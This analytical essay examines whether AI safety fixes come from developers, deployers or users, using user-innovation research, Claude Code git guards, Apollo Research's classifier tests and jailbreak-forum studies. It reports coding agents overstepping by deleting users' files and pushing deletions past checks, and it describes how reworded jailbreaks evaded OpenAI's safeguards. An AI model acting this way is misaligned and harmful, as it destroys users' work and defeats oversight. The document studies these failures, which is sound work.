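# Do Safety Fixes for AI Systems Come from Developers or Deployers?

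## Developers, deployers, users and what counts as a safety fix

A safety fix for an AI system is a change that makes a harmful failure rarer or less serious. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most widely used AI models. Hospitals, banks, software firms and individuals use those models, and some of them run into failures that the developers missed in testing. Scholars of user innovation have found that in many industries users, rather than manufacturers, invent many of a product's improvements. Whether AI safety follows the same pattern is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a safety fix.

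Programmers now hand much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. Many also use Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project. Git reliably protects only work that the programmer has "committed", or saved as a version. Terraphim's *Git Safety Guard* reports that on 17 December 2025 an agent ran a Git command that restored files to an earlier state, removing hours of uncommitted work. Someone later recovered the files from Git's leftover data. The guard built in response checks each command before an agent runs it and blocks those on a list. It plugs into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

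That account comes from the guard's own publisher and identifies neither the agent nor the owner of the files, so it is weak evidence for the details. The general pattern is better supported, because the reason given for the guard is much the same as that given for CC Safety Net, a similar script, and for Destructive Command Guard, which began as a Python script by the programmer Jeffrey Emanuel.

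Half a year after the incident, the developer, Anthropic, added its own check to Claude Code. Version 2.1.183, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) dates to 19 June 2026, blocks four Git operations that throw work away, unless the user asked to discard it. The block applies in "auto mode", where an automated check replaces a person's approval. Anthropic describes the change in one line of its release notes, without crediting a user or mentioning an outside script. All four operations also appear on the lists of Terraphim and CC Safety Net, but this is weak evidence of copying because they are the obvious ways to lose uncommitted work in Git.

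The person whose files were deleted, the people who wrote scripts and Anthropic can each claim credit for the fix. Anthropic's claim is stronger than the order of events suggests. The scripts refuse a listed command whatever the user has said, while Anthropic's check tries to work out whether the user wanted the deletion. The scripts also depend on "hooks", a feature of Claude Code that lets an outside program inspect a command before it runs. Anthropic's manual explains hooks with a sample script that blocks a different deletion command.

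### The parties, in ordinary use and in law

A developer, as the term is used here, is an organisation that trains an AI model and supplies it to others. People who write software often call themselves developers too, so "programmer" is the safer word for them. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses someone else's model in a product or process, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a rented model. A user is a person who uses the resulting system. An outside researcher studies or tests a system without having built it or depending on it, often for pay or credit.

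*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act divides the roles differently. A "provider" is a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A company that sells a chatbot under its own brand, using a model it rents from OpenAI, is therefore the chatbot's provider, even though it did not train the model. A "deployer" is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional, so a hobbyist who runs an agent on a personal project is not a deployer.

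Legal roles can also change or be unclear. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that one organisation can hold different roles for different systems. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) finds the provider definition unclear where a client outsources development, because the Act does not specify how much control makes the client a provider. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that reworks a diagnostic system to make it safer might therefore become the system's provider. A tally of fixes by legal role would then credit the hospital's work to providers, and this error is more likely with larger fixes. The everyday definitions are better for studying where fixes come from.

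### Failures and defences

Much of the evidence on who finds which flaws is about deliberate attacks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, and these instructions divert the system from the user's request. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak, but is the victim of a prompt injection and so has good reason to complain.

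The December deletion was neither, because it involved no attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has two categories for such failures. In "overeager" behaviour, the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what a command will affect and assumes that a shared resource is disposable.

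A guardrail is a check or limit placed around a model, such as a filter, a blocked action or a restriction on access. A permission prompt is an agent's request for a person's approval before it acts. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default under which Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The attackers can be people or AI models trained for the job, which are called automated attackers. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

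### Discovery, design and adoption

A fix has three stages, which different people can carry out. Discovery is finding the failure, design is devising a remedy, and adoption is making the remedy part of the system that others use.

In the Git episode, users discovered that agents destroy work, and Anthropic seems to have learned this separately. Its internal log of agents' missteps includes a case in which an agent deleted remote Git branches after misreading an instruction. Both groups designed remedies. Users wrote lists, and Anthropic built a classifier, a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and decides whether to block them.

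Adoption seems to favour developers much more heavily. A script protects only the people who install it. Anthropic's check at first covered only those who had chosen auto mode, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on three of its subscription plans would start in that mode. No user could have made that change. Deployers have some of this power over their own staff. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

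Later improvements to the same check came from both an outside company and the developer. Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, for a two-week trial. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic a set that the classifier had missed, along with recommendations. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, including the state of the Git repository, which shows what a deletion would destroy. Apollo then retested the classifier with attacks it had held back. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately worse than anything an agent would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't indicate how often the classifier would miss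 problems in ordinary use. Apollo found the weaknesses and contributed to the design of the fix, and Anthropic did the rest. The origins of this fix are unusually clear because Anthropic named Apollo and described what changed.

The cycle can start again after a fix is adopted, when a user finds a gap in it and tries to close it. Karakun (2026), a software firm's site, carries a programmer's report of an agent that pushed a deletion to the main copy of a project in August 2026. Neither the model nor Anthropic's classifier stopped it. The programmer points out that hooks would have been a poor safeguard because they check only the text of a command, so they cannot detect that a Python script it starts will push changes. Protecting the main copy on the server would also block the agent's owner, who wanted to keep making small changes directly, because the agent works under the owner's account.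 For serious work, the programmer recommends giving the agent a separate account that cannot bypass the protection. For personal projects, the programmer wanted a hard limit that applied to the agent but not to its owner.

### Inside the model, around it, or in how people work

Who can make a fix depends partly on what it changes. Some fixes change the model itself through further training. Others change the software around the model, for example by adding filters, hooks or permission prompts. Others change only how people work with the technology.

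Replies on the support forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, contain all of these. In the thread *Source file deletion*, a user reported lost files, and the reply said that work was under way to make the models more careful with destructive commands. In the meantime, it advised against letting the agent run shell commands unattended on unfamiliar tasks. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, several agents sharing one set of files had overwritten each other's work, and one then ran a destructive git recovery. The advice included two controls outside the model, an approval setting and a blocking hook, and two user habits, committing before starting and giving each agent its own copy of the files.

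Written instructions are a borderline case. Many programmers keep a file of standing rules for their agent, such as "never discard uncommitted work". These rules are outside the model but work only if the model obeys them. CC Safety Net's author considers them "soft" and wrote the script because the rules had failed.

Users and deployers can seldom retrain a model that they rent, though they can retrain one whose weights the developer has published. A study that counts only changes to models will therefore find that developers make nearly all the fixes, even if users supplied every idea. Users and deployers can freely change their working practices, but they rarely announce changes such as committing work more often, so public records will tend to understate what they contribute.

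### Classifying people by how they gain

User-innovation research classifies innovators by how they expect to gain, a rule that comes from the MIT scholar Eric von Hippel. Users expect to gain by using an innovation, and manufacturers expect to gain by selling it. Both firms and individuals can be users, and the label depends on the particular innovation. Boeing is a manufacturer when it improves the aircraft it sells, but a user when it improves a machine tool for its own factory.

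The Git scripts are easy to classify under this rule. Emanuel wrote his to protect work from agents, so he counts as a user even though he later gave the tool away. Other people are harder to classify.

Bounty hunters earn money by reporting flaws. They have no product to sell, and they don't gain as users because the flaw may never have affected their own work. "Outside researchers" is a better label, since counting them as users merely because they work outside the developer would inflate users' share of safety fixes. Someone who happens to find a flaw at work and then claims a bounty is both a user and an outside researcher.

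A security vendor profits from sales, so under the rule it counts as a manufacturer, though of a protective product and not of the model. In December 2025 a Mac owner reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted the whole home directory when asked to tidy an old project. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, retold the story while promoting its own way of containing agents. A user found the failure and Docker, as a supplier, offered a remedy that may well be good, but neither "developer" nor "deployer" describes Docker's role.

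Programmers who build on models and also write about them gain both by protecting their own work and by drawing an audience. Simon Willison's blog publicised the same deletion (Willison, 2025). He had not found the failure and offered no remedy in that post, so a strict count would exclude him, although such publicity may be how a developer learns of a problem. Matt Pocock's site AI Hero published a hook that blocks dangerous Git commands, which grew out of his own work with agents. Under the rule, he is a user if he wrote it to protect that work and a supplier if he wrote it to draw an audience. He probably had both motives, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

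How the developer's own employees are classified matters most for the totals. Anthropic's staff write software with Claude Code every day and encounter its mistakes as other users do. To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them. The employees who noticed those actions were acting as users, but the company that used what they found to develop a product feature gains from selling it. Applying the rule most faithfully seems to mean treating the discovery as a user's and the design as the developer's. Studies that classify by employer will credit both to the developer.

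Five parties in these episodes noticed that a coding agent could do damage. The table labels each party by its main source of gain, then gives a second label that a reasonable person might choose instead.

| Party | What it noticed | Label by main gain | Other possible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Mac owner | An agent deleted a home directory | User | User |
| Jeffrey Emanuel | Agents destroyed uncommitted work | User | Tool supplier |
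| Karakun's programmer | An agent pushed a deletion past the existing checks | User | User |
| Anthropic's staff | Agents overstepped in the staff's own sessions | Developer | User |
| Apollo Research | Some attacks got past the classifier | Outside researcher | Developer's contractor |

When the parties are classified by their main gain, users account for three of the five discoveries. The number rises to four if Anthropic's staff count as users, and falls to two if the staff stay with the developer but Emanuel counts as a supplier. The five parties were hand-picked and are not a representative sample, but the difference between two and four comes entirely from how they are classified.

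The unit of counting matters as much. Emanuel, Terraphim, Pocock and CC Safety Net's author all published similar scripts, and some may have borrowed from others. A count of designs could come out at four user fixes against Anthropic's one, or one against one if the scripts are treated as a single design. A count of people protected would probably favour Anthropic, whose check is now on by default.

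## What research on user innovation found and what it predicts for AI safety

*The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) credits an invention to the person or firm that first develops it to a useful state and has documented output to prove it. Under that rule, a programmer who made a homemade Git guard gets credit ahead of Anthropic, which added a check later, even if Anthropic's check protects many more people. Von Hippel and his students applied the rule to nine industrial fields and found that the results varied widely among them.

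| Field | Innovations studied | By users | By manufacturers | By suppliers and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments | 111 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Semiconductor and circuit-board processes | 49 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| Pultrusion machinery (for making fibreglass rods and beams) | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Tractor shovels | 16 | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| Engineering plastics | 5 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
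| Plastics additives | 16 | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| Equipment that uses industrial gases | 12 | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Equipment that uses thermoplastics | 14 | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Wire-termination equipment | 20 | 11% | 33% | 56% |

The percentages leave out innovations for which the researchers lacked data, including 17 in scientific instruments. The scientific instruments sample is the largest, but 63 of its 111 innovations were minor improvements to a single instrument, the transmission electron microscope. Von Hippel had also meant to collect minor improvements to three other kinds of instrument, but he gave up because the people involved couldn't remember them reliably. Many AI safety fixes are small too, so anyone who tries to trace them probably faces the same problem.

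Users can innovate without a laboratory. The firms behind nine of the ten pultrusion innovations were job shops with no research department and usually nobody trained in plastics. Typically, a firm received a large order, such as one for thousands of feet of fishing-rod blank, and someone on the factory floor built a machine from whatever parts were available.

A field can be full of clever user fixes and still get nearly all its lasting improvements from manufacturers, so stories about users' fixes can mislead. Von Hippel's team found this with tractor shovels, the wheeled loaders that dig out roads after heavy snow. Manufacturers had developed 15 of the 16 innovations, and the exception was a coupler for swapping attachments, which a farmer built for his own farm. The team had expected users to dominate because people in the construction business had told them about firms that rebuilt a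 machine overnight to meet a deadline. Users had sometimes got partway to an invention, for example by wrapping tyres in steel chains before a manufacturer brought out steel-shod tyres. The Git scripts could be a similar partial step.

Von Hippel attributes the differences between fields to expected profit, arguing that whoever stands to gain most from an innovation tends to develop it. A factory can use a better machine in secret and stay ahead of its rivals, but a machine builder has to reveal the improvement to sell it. The explanation holds only if the parties cannot easily swap roles and if they profit from using or selling the innovation themselves rather than by licensing it to others.

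### Lead users

Within a field, some users innovate far more than others. A lead user meets a need months or years before most of the market and expects to gain a great deal from solving it. Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards, where the trend was towards packing components more densely. They asked 136 people at firms that used such software how dense the firm's boards were, how satisfied it was with the software on sale and whether it had built its own. A cluster analysis, which groups respondents with similar answers, put 38 in a lead-user group and the other 98 in a second group. In the lead-user group, 87% had built their own system, compared with 1% of the rest.

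That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because whether a firm had built its own system was one of the answers used to sort the groups. It separated them better than any other answer, so a wide gap was almost bound to appear. Two other results are more convincing. Across the whole sample, 23% had built their own system, although suppliers had told the researchers that the cost would make this rare. One firm had spent more than 25 person-years on its system. Urban and von Hippel also asked experts from five lead-user firms to specify an ideal system, using only features that at least one of them had already built. In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), von Hippel reports that users preferred this design to the best commercial product even at twice the price.

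Estimates of how common user innovation is depend on who is surveyed. Von Hippel gathers surveys from eight fields, in which between 10% and 38% of respondents had developed or modified a product for their own use. He warns that innovators are more likely to answer such surveys, and that most of the samples were people who care a lot about the product, such as surgeons asked about surgical equipment. National surveys give much lower figures. *The User Innovation Paradigm* (Gambardella, Raasch and von Hippel, 2017) reports that 6.1% of adults in the United Kingdom, 5.2% in the United States and 3.7% in Japan had developed or modified a consumer product.

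Of the eight surveys, the closest precedent for AI safety is Nikolaus Franke and von Hippel's survey on Apache, free web-server software whose code anyone may change. They asked 131 technically skilled webmasters about its security features. Von Hippel reports that the webmasters' needs varied widely and that many would have paid a lot to get exactly what they wanted. About 19% had modified the software to suit themselves, and they were significantly more satisfied than the others. So some users do build their own defences, even in a field as technical as server security. But these webmasters could all change Apache's code, which no outsider can do with Claude or GPT, and they were protecting servers they ran themselves.

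Pamela Morrison, John Roberts and von Hippel surveyed 102 Australian libraries and found that 26% had modified their computerised catalogue well beyond the settings its supplier provided. Nine had added internet search before their suppliers offered it. Managers at two suppliers judged 25 of 39 modifications to be of at least medium commercial importance, but thought their firms had learned anything new from only 10–20% of them. The suppliers already knew about most of the needs and, as von Hippel suggests, may not have expected to profit from meeting them so early. A user's fix that comes out before the developer's is therefore poor evidence that the developer hadn't noticed the problem.

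### Faults that appeared only in use

Most of this research concerns new products, but von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, studied faults, which are closer to safety. A computer manufacturer had built two new machines for its own factories, one to inspect solder paste on circuit boards and one to place chips on the boards. After installation, 27 faults serious enough to repair turned up, and nobody had expected 22 of them. Factory staff were the first to notice all 22. The sample favoured factory staff, though, because it left out any fault that the designers had caught in the laboratory.

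One surprise involved a machine that placed chips on boards, using a camera to find the metal patterns on each board. The camera worked well on the sample boards the factory had supplied, which all happened to be green, but in the factory it failed on light yellow boards. The staff knew that colours varied but not that this mattered, and the designers had never thought to ask. Colour became relevant only when the designers chose a camera, and even then it was one of many properties of the boards, including weight, flexibility and chemical composition.

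Missing information explains only some of the failures. In 5 of the 22 cases, people in the factory knew the relevant fact and the designers didn't. In 10, the designers had the information but didn't see what it implied. For instance, they knew the factory used solder paste but tested with adhesive tape, because paste would have brought the laboratory under rules for hazardous materials, and the chips slid sideways on real paste. The other 7 faults came from changes after installation, mostly because users had learned to want something different from the machine. An AI developer that tests an agent on dummy files is making much the same substitution as the designers who tested with tape, for equally sensible reasons.

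Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, followed the repair of the same 27 faults and found that the engineers who had designed the machines, rather than the factory staff who noticed the faults, kept the main responsibility for diagnosing and repairing them. The engineers understood only 2 of the 27 without seeing the problem, and in all but six cases they travelled to the plant, although moving between laboratory and plant meant two to three hours of driving. When one machine's placements began to drift, the engineer concluded over the telephone that the staff were programming it wrongly, though they assured him that they weren't. When he visited, he saw at once that two screws on the camera had worked loose. Anyone in the factory could have checked the screws, but nobody there had a reason to, and the engineer didn't think of them until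 he saw them.

### Why users build things for themselves

The explanation for user innovation starts with varied needs. A manufacturer makes money by selling one design to many customers, which leaves those with unusual needs dissatisfied. These customers could hire a specialist, but a specialist will want to reuse the methods and materials it already has, even where something else would suit them better. Users who do the work themselves avoid this conflict of interest.

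Sticky information adds to the user's advantage. Information is stickier the more it costs to move it to where someone needs it, in a form that person can use. The cost can be high because the knowledge is hard to put into words, the recipient lacks the background to absorb it, or there is so much of it, as with the properties of a circuit board. Von Hippel cites a study of 26 international technology transfers in which moving the information accounted for 19% of total project costs on average, and 59% in one case. Innovators therefore rely on what they already know, which is their needs and circumstances if they are users and their technology if they are manufacturers.

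Users and manufacturers develop different kinds of improvements because they have different knowledge. William Riggs and von Hippel traced 64 improvements to two kinds of scientific instrument. Users made 82% of the improvements that let an instrument do something new, but only 13% of those that made it more convenient or reliable. Stickiness might not be the cause of this difference, because new functions may simply be less profitable to sell. Susumu Ogawa therefore studied 24 inventory systems that the equipment maker NEC had developed jointly with Seven-Eleven Japan, controlling for the profit each side expected. The stickier the retailer's knowledge of its needs, the more of the related design work the retailer did itself.

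The prediction for AI safety depends largely on which of these categories a fix belongs to. A script that stops an agent from deleting uncommitted work gives the agent's owner a new control. A change that makes a classifier miss fewer dangerous commands improves reliability. If the pattern in instruments carries over, we should expect users to often be first with new kinds of guard, and developers to do most of the work of making them reliable. Someone who regards safety as a branch of reliability would expect developers to lead on almost all safety fixes.

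Innovation also takes little extra effort for people who are already doing the activity. Von Hippel describes a mountain biker who took his feet off the pedals during jumps. The pedals spun, which made it hard to get his feet back on before landing, and he could test a solution every time he went riding. In a survey of 291 mountain bikers, 19% had built new or modified equipment. Only 16% of these innovators strongly agreed that they had learned something new to do it, and most drew on their jobs or hobbies. Von Hippel calls this situation a low-cost innovation niche. The niche is narrow, because a rider who wants to solve somebody else's problem has to learn that person's kind of riding first. A hospital pharmacist who checks an AI system's dosage suggestions every day occupies a similar niche, and so does a programmer who works with agents.

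Users often give away what they build. Von Hippel defines free revealing as giving up all intellectual property rights in an innovation and letting everyone have access to it. Keeping an innovation exclusive is difficult anyway, because patents protect poorly in most industries and secrets leak. Edwin Mansfield studied 100 American firms and found that rivals usually learned of development decisions within 12 to 18 months. A user who isn't selling the innovation may lose little when others copy it, and may gain from their improvements.

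Giving something away doesn't ensure that anyone takes it up. The Australian libraries freely revealed 56% of their modifications. They didn't share the rest because they had nowhere convenient to do so or thought them too specialised to interest others. In the national surveys that Gambardella and colleagues cite, 17% of British consumers' innovations spread to other people or firms, compared with about 5% or 6% of American and Japanese ones. Many innovators find it unrewarding to write instructions for strangers.

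Manufacturers can make it easier for users to innovate by giving them what von Hippel calls a toolkit, a set of tools for designing, prototyping and testing a product. The tools incorporate the manufacturer's technical knowledge, so people who aren't specialists can make a version that fits their needs exactly without having to explain those needs to the manufacturer. Claude Code's hooks are a partial example. A user who knows which commands are dangerous in a particular project can block them without understanding the model. What manufacturers allow users to change also affects which products they innovate on. Von Hippel and Stan Finkelstein found that users of clinical chemistry analysers, machines that run medical tests, concentrated their experiments on the brands that were cheaper to modify.

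### Who would pay for a fix

In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent with an old billing system, and the agent sometimes issues the same refund twice. The duplicates cost the company $30,000, and a check to catch them costs $20,000 to build. The company gains $10,000 by building the check, even if no other company wants it. The model's developer could build the same check, but it would have to learn how the billing system works. If that cost another $12,000, the total would be $32,000, which is more than the $30,000 the check would save the only company that needs it.

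Suppose instead that 10,000 deployers each lose $1,000 to the same fault, and that a fix costs $5,000. The fix is worth $10 million in total, but a deployer that built it alone would lose $4,000. Six deployers could come out ahead by sharing the cost, if they found one another and agreed on how to split it. The developer already has all 10,000 as customers, so it can cover the cost by capturing one two-thousandth of the gain. A security vendor or an open-source project might also pool the gains. Gambardella and colleagues assume in their model that features worth a little to each of many users come only from producers.

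In many real cases, several users want the same thing, but too few to interest a manufacturer. Von Hippel's model of the decision shows that each may then pay to develop it separately. Eight companies with the refund problem could spend $160,000 on eight versions of a $20,000 check. The several similar Git scripts seem to be a small example of this waste, which free revealing can reduce.

The example also depends on the price of programming, which coding agents are lowering. If the fix for the common fault cost $800 instead of $5,000, each of the 10,000 deployers would gain $200 by building its own. Cheaper programming would move design towards users in this case, but they would duplicate each other's work, together spending $8 million on a fix that a single supplier could have made for $800.

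### When it pays to help users

Gambardella and colleagues ask when a firm should support innovating users and whether it will do so soon enough. In their model, the firm divides its projects between its own research and help for users, such as design tools. Helping users brings the firm ideas it can build into its product, but also makes it easier for people to produce their own version instead of buying the firm's.

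The trade-off comes down to a comparison of two quantities. Let σ be the share of users who are able to innovate, and let λ be the fraction of the shared features' value that people can get without buying the product. With some convenient values for the other terms (the firm and its users equally productive, everyone equally good at copying, and the two kinds of work fairly strong complements), the firm earns more by supporting users when

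(1 − λ)(1 + √σ)² > 1.

The first factor represents lost sales, and the second represents the extra value that users create. If people can get 30% of the value without buying, supporting users is profitable once about 4% of them can innovate. If they can get 50%, the threshold is about 17%. These percentages are only illustrations, because the model is theoretical and the values are invented.

Gambardella and colleagues argue that firms switch to supporting user innovation later than is best for society. Economists usually measure welfare as producers' profits plus the surplus consumers get from what they buy. This model also counts a "tinkering surplus", the net benefit people get from making things for themselves, including enjoyment and learning. Someone who spends $10 making an item worth $30 to them has a tinkering surplus of $20. Firms receive none of this surplus, so it doesn't affect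 their decision whether to support users. In some markets, society would therefore gain from that support even though the firm earns more without it. In the model, policies that make users more productive, such as subsidised access to design tools, never reduce welfare if they are worth their cost. Subsidies for producers' research can reduce it by encouraging firms to keep working alone.

It is doubtful how far this applies to AI safety. The economic model covers individual consumers, whereas many deployers are firms. The delay in the model also comes largely from the fear of losing sales, and a homemade guard for Claude Code does not replace Claude Code. For tools of this kind λ is close to zero, so the inequality holds as soon as any users can innovate. Developers should therefore be fairly willing to offer hooks, although they may spend too little on them because they still ignore the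 tinkering surplus. λ would be high if a developer published an AI model's weights, because anyone with the hardware could then run it without paying the developer. Under the economic model, developers therefore have a commercial reason to withhold weights.

### Predictions for AI safety

None of these researchers was studying AI safety, so any prediction about it is an inference from other industries.

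Who discovers a failure should depend on the kind of failure, since discovery comes before anyone decides where to put a fix. As with the yellow boards, users and deployers should be the first to notice failures that arise from local conditions, such as an unusual billing system or a shared folder that an agent takes to be disposable. Universal jailbreaks work in much the same way wherever someone tries them, so outside researchers and the developer's own testers can look for them without working in a bank or a hospital, and should find most of them. Among users, a disproportionate share of discoveries should come from lead users, who give agents difficult work and wide permissions before others are willing to.

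Design and adoption should depend more on where the fix goes.

| Place of the fix | Who should design it | How it should spread |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Developers, except where the weights are public | To everyone who uses the new version |
| Around the model | Users and deployers for local or new needs; developers and vendors for common ones | Slowly, until a developer or vendor adopts it |
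| In how people work | Users and deployers | From one workplace to another, often unrecorded |

Fixes around the model should also follow a typical order. A few users make crude versions, some of them publish, and the developer releases a more polished version when enough customers have the same need. The Git episode fits, but it is one case, and it helped suggest the idea. Evidence that developers regularly spot local failures before the people affected by them would count against the prediction, as would evidence that deployers with an expensive problem and the means to solve it wait for their supplier to act.

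### Where the analogy is weak

The users who innovated in these studies were mostly solving their own problems. Von Hippel recounts that windsurfers who jumped waves in Hawaii in the 1970s kept flying off their boards in mid-air and hurting their feet and legs, so they added footstraps. AI systems, however, often harm people other than the deployer. A customer who is wrongly refused a loan because of a bank's model can't alter the model and may never learn of the mistake. Suppose that a fix costs the bank $20,000, saves it $5,000 in complaints and saves its customers $100,000. The bank has no financial reason to build the fix unless the law or the prospect of bad publicity makes the customers' losses its own. Von Hippel's reasoning about expected profit still applies, but here it predicts that nobody will act. Research on user innovation is therefore a better guide to failures such as deleted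 files than to discrimination or fraud.

Users who jailbreak a system may not want it fixed. A jailbreaker who wants the forbidden output is an innovating user by von Hippel's definition, and a fix would destroy the innovation, so the jailbreaker has good reason to hide it from the developer. When jailbreakers freely reveal their methods to each other, the attack spreads, at least until the developer hears of it too. The usual reasons users share innovations therefore can't be relied on to produce fixes. A reward can give the finder a reason to report the flaw.

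Another difference is that Apache's webmasters could change any part of the software, whereas a deployer that rents a closed model can only work around it. If deployers behave like the users of clinical analysers, they will put their effort into the parts they can modify, even if retraining the model would work better. The large number of filters and scripts around closed models is therefore weak evidence that fixes work best outside the model.

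Unlike the engineers in the factory study, AI developers can also keep records of what people asked a system to do and what it did, and can examine a failure without visiting the site. This makes some knowledge from the field much less sticky and should shift discovery towards developers, though it is hard to say how far. In 10 of the 22 surprises that von Hippel and Tyre studied, the designers had the necessary information but overlooked its significance, so it is not clear that more data would have helped. Usage records also leave out much of what surrounds the system. In the factory, a log might have shown the engineer that placements were drifting, but not that the screws were loose.

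Usage data may capture users' needs better than their solutions. Von Hippel complains that when a customer describes something they built to make a task more convenient, conventional market researchers record a demand for convenience and leave out the invention. Similarly, a developer that counts how often people refuse an agent's deletions would learn that deletions are a problem but might never see the script that one of those people wrote to prevent them.

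Finally, AI developers are heavy users of their own products. One plastic in von Hippel's 1988 study came from General Electric, which both sold the material and used perhaps half of its early output, so von Hippel credited half the innovation to a user and half to a manufacturer. He was glad such cases were rare in his samples, because he often couldn't tell which role had motivated the work. Developers of coding agents normally have both roles, and their staff can run into a failure, understand it and fix it without any knowledge leaving the company. That advantage should be large in programming and much smaller in work the developer's staff don't do, such as nursing or handling insurance claims.

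## Public records of who shares jailbreaks first

People have posted jailbreaks online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, usually with a date and an account name. Researchers can therefore follow how jailbreaks spread, which is harder for failures that people report in private. However, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, traces phone jailbreaking to the first iPhone in 2007 but finds no single well-documented first event for AI jailbreaking.

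### What the forums recorded in 2023

The fullest record covers ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts, and two public datasets. Most were ordinary, such as instructions for acting as a translator. The researchers identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the tags posters chose and where they posted. As a check, three people separately labelled a sample of 400 prompts, and their labels agreed almost perfectly.

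The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 (about 79%) shared only once. Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and averaged nine jailbreaks each. The busiest account shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing. Their figures work out to roughly 630 jailbreaks from the one-time posters and about 250 from the 28 persistent accounts, although many of these were probably variants of jailbreaks already in circulation.

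To see how jailbreaks spread, the researchers grouped those with similar wording and found 131 clusters. They call these "communities", though each is a group of texts, not people. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger ones came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The earliest large cluster began on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later.

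Jailbreaks generally appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. From September, however, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks, and two of the large clusters appeared only on the website FlowGPT. Some of the delays were probably deliberate. One cluster that started on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found messages in which users asked others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

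A jailbreak's first post can come well after its discovery. Shen and colleagues found fewer than ten jailbreaks from December 2022, but *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes people sharing many screenshots of jailbreaks when ChatGPT came out, particularly on Twitter and Reddit. Shen and colleagues' 14 sources include Twitter only through a dataset of 50 prompts taken from Twitter and Reddit images, none of which counted as a jailbreak. The record therefore seems to miss much of the first burst of discovery.

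### How OpenAI's model changed

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the jailbreaks kept working. They took five from each of the 11 large clusters, 55 in all, and combined them with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policies restricted, ranging from malware to legal advice. They counted a jailbreak as successful when the model answered the question. They ran the test on three versions of GPT-3.5, then repeated it with 129 jailbreaks from the smaller clusters.

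| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with no jailbreak | Average for the 55 | Best of the 55 | Average for the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% |

In the November version, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks (about 71%) succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The model still answered restricted questions as often as before when people asked them directly (first column), which suggests that OpenAI had not simply made it stricter. It also refused to say what one plus one is when the question came with some of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard against jailbreaks.

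The safeguard was easy to get around. Small rewordings raised the success rate of the best jailbreak from 48% to as much as 86%, and the average from 10% to as much as 39%. Three of the 129 less popular jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording. OpenAI seems to have done more to block particular texts, or texts very similar to them, than to fix the weakness they exploited.

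None of this shows that OpenAI learned from the forums. It could have found the same jailbreaks in ChatGPT's own traffic, or its testers could have written similar ones. If it was watching the forums, it reacted slowly, since one of the most effective jailbreaks had been online for more than 240 days. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations. When they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the Vicuna model, had acknowledged the report.

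### Why people look for jailbreaks

Motives are hard to infer from a list of posts, so in December 2022 and January 2023 Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, security testers, an artist and someone who managed inventory on a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about the harm models could do, and one wanted to show people that OpenAI did not have its systems under control. Some did the work professionally or hoped to be hired for it, and many mentioned the social credit from a popular post.

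All 28 participants said they meant no harm. Inie and colleagues studied people who shared their methods openly, so their sample was unlikely to show otherwise. People who asked others on Discord to keep jailbreaks secret may have had different motives.

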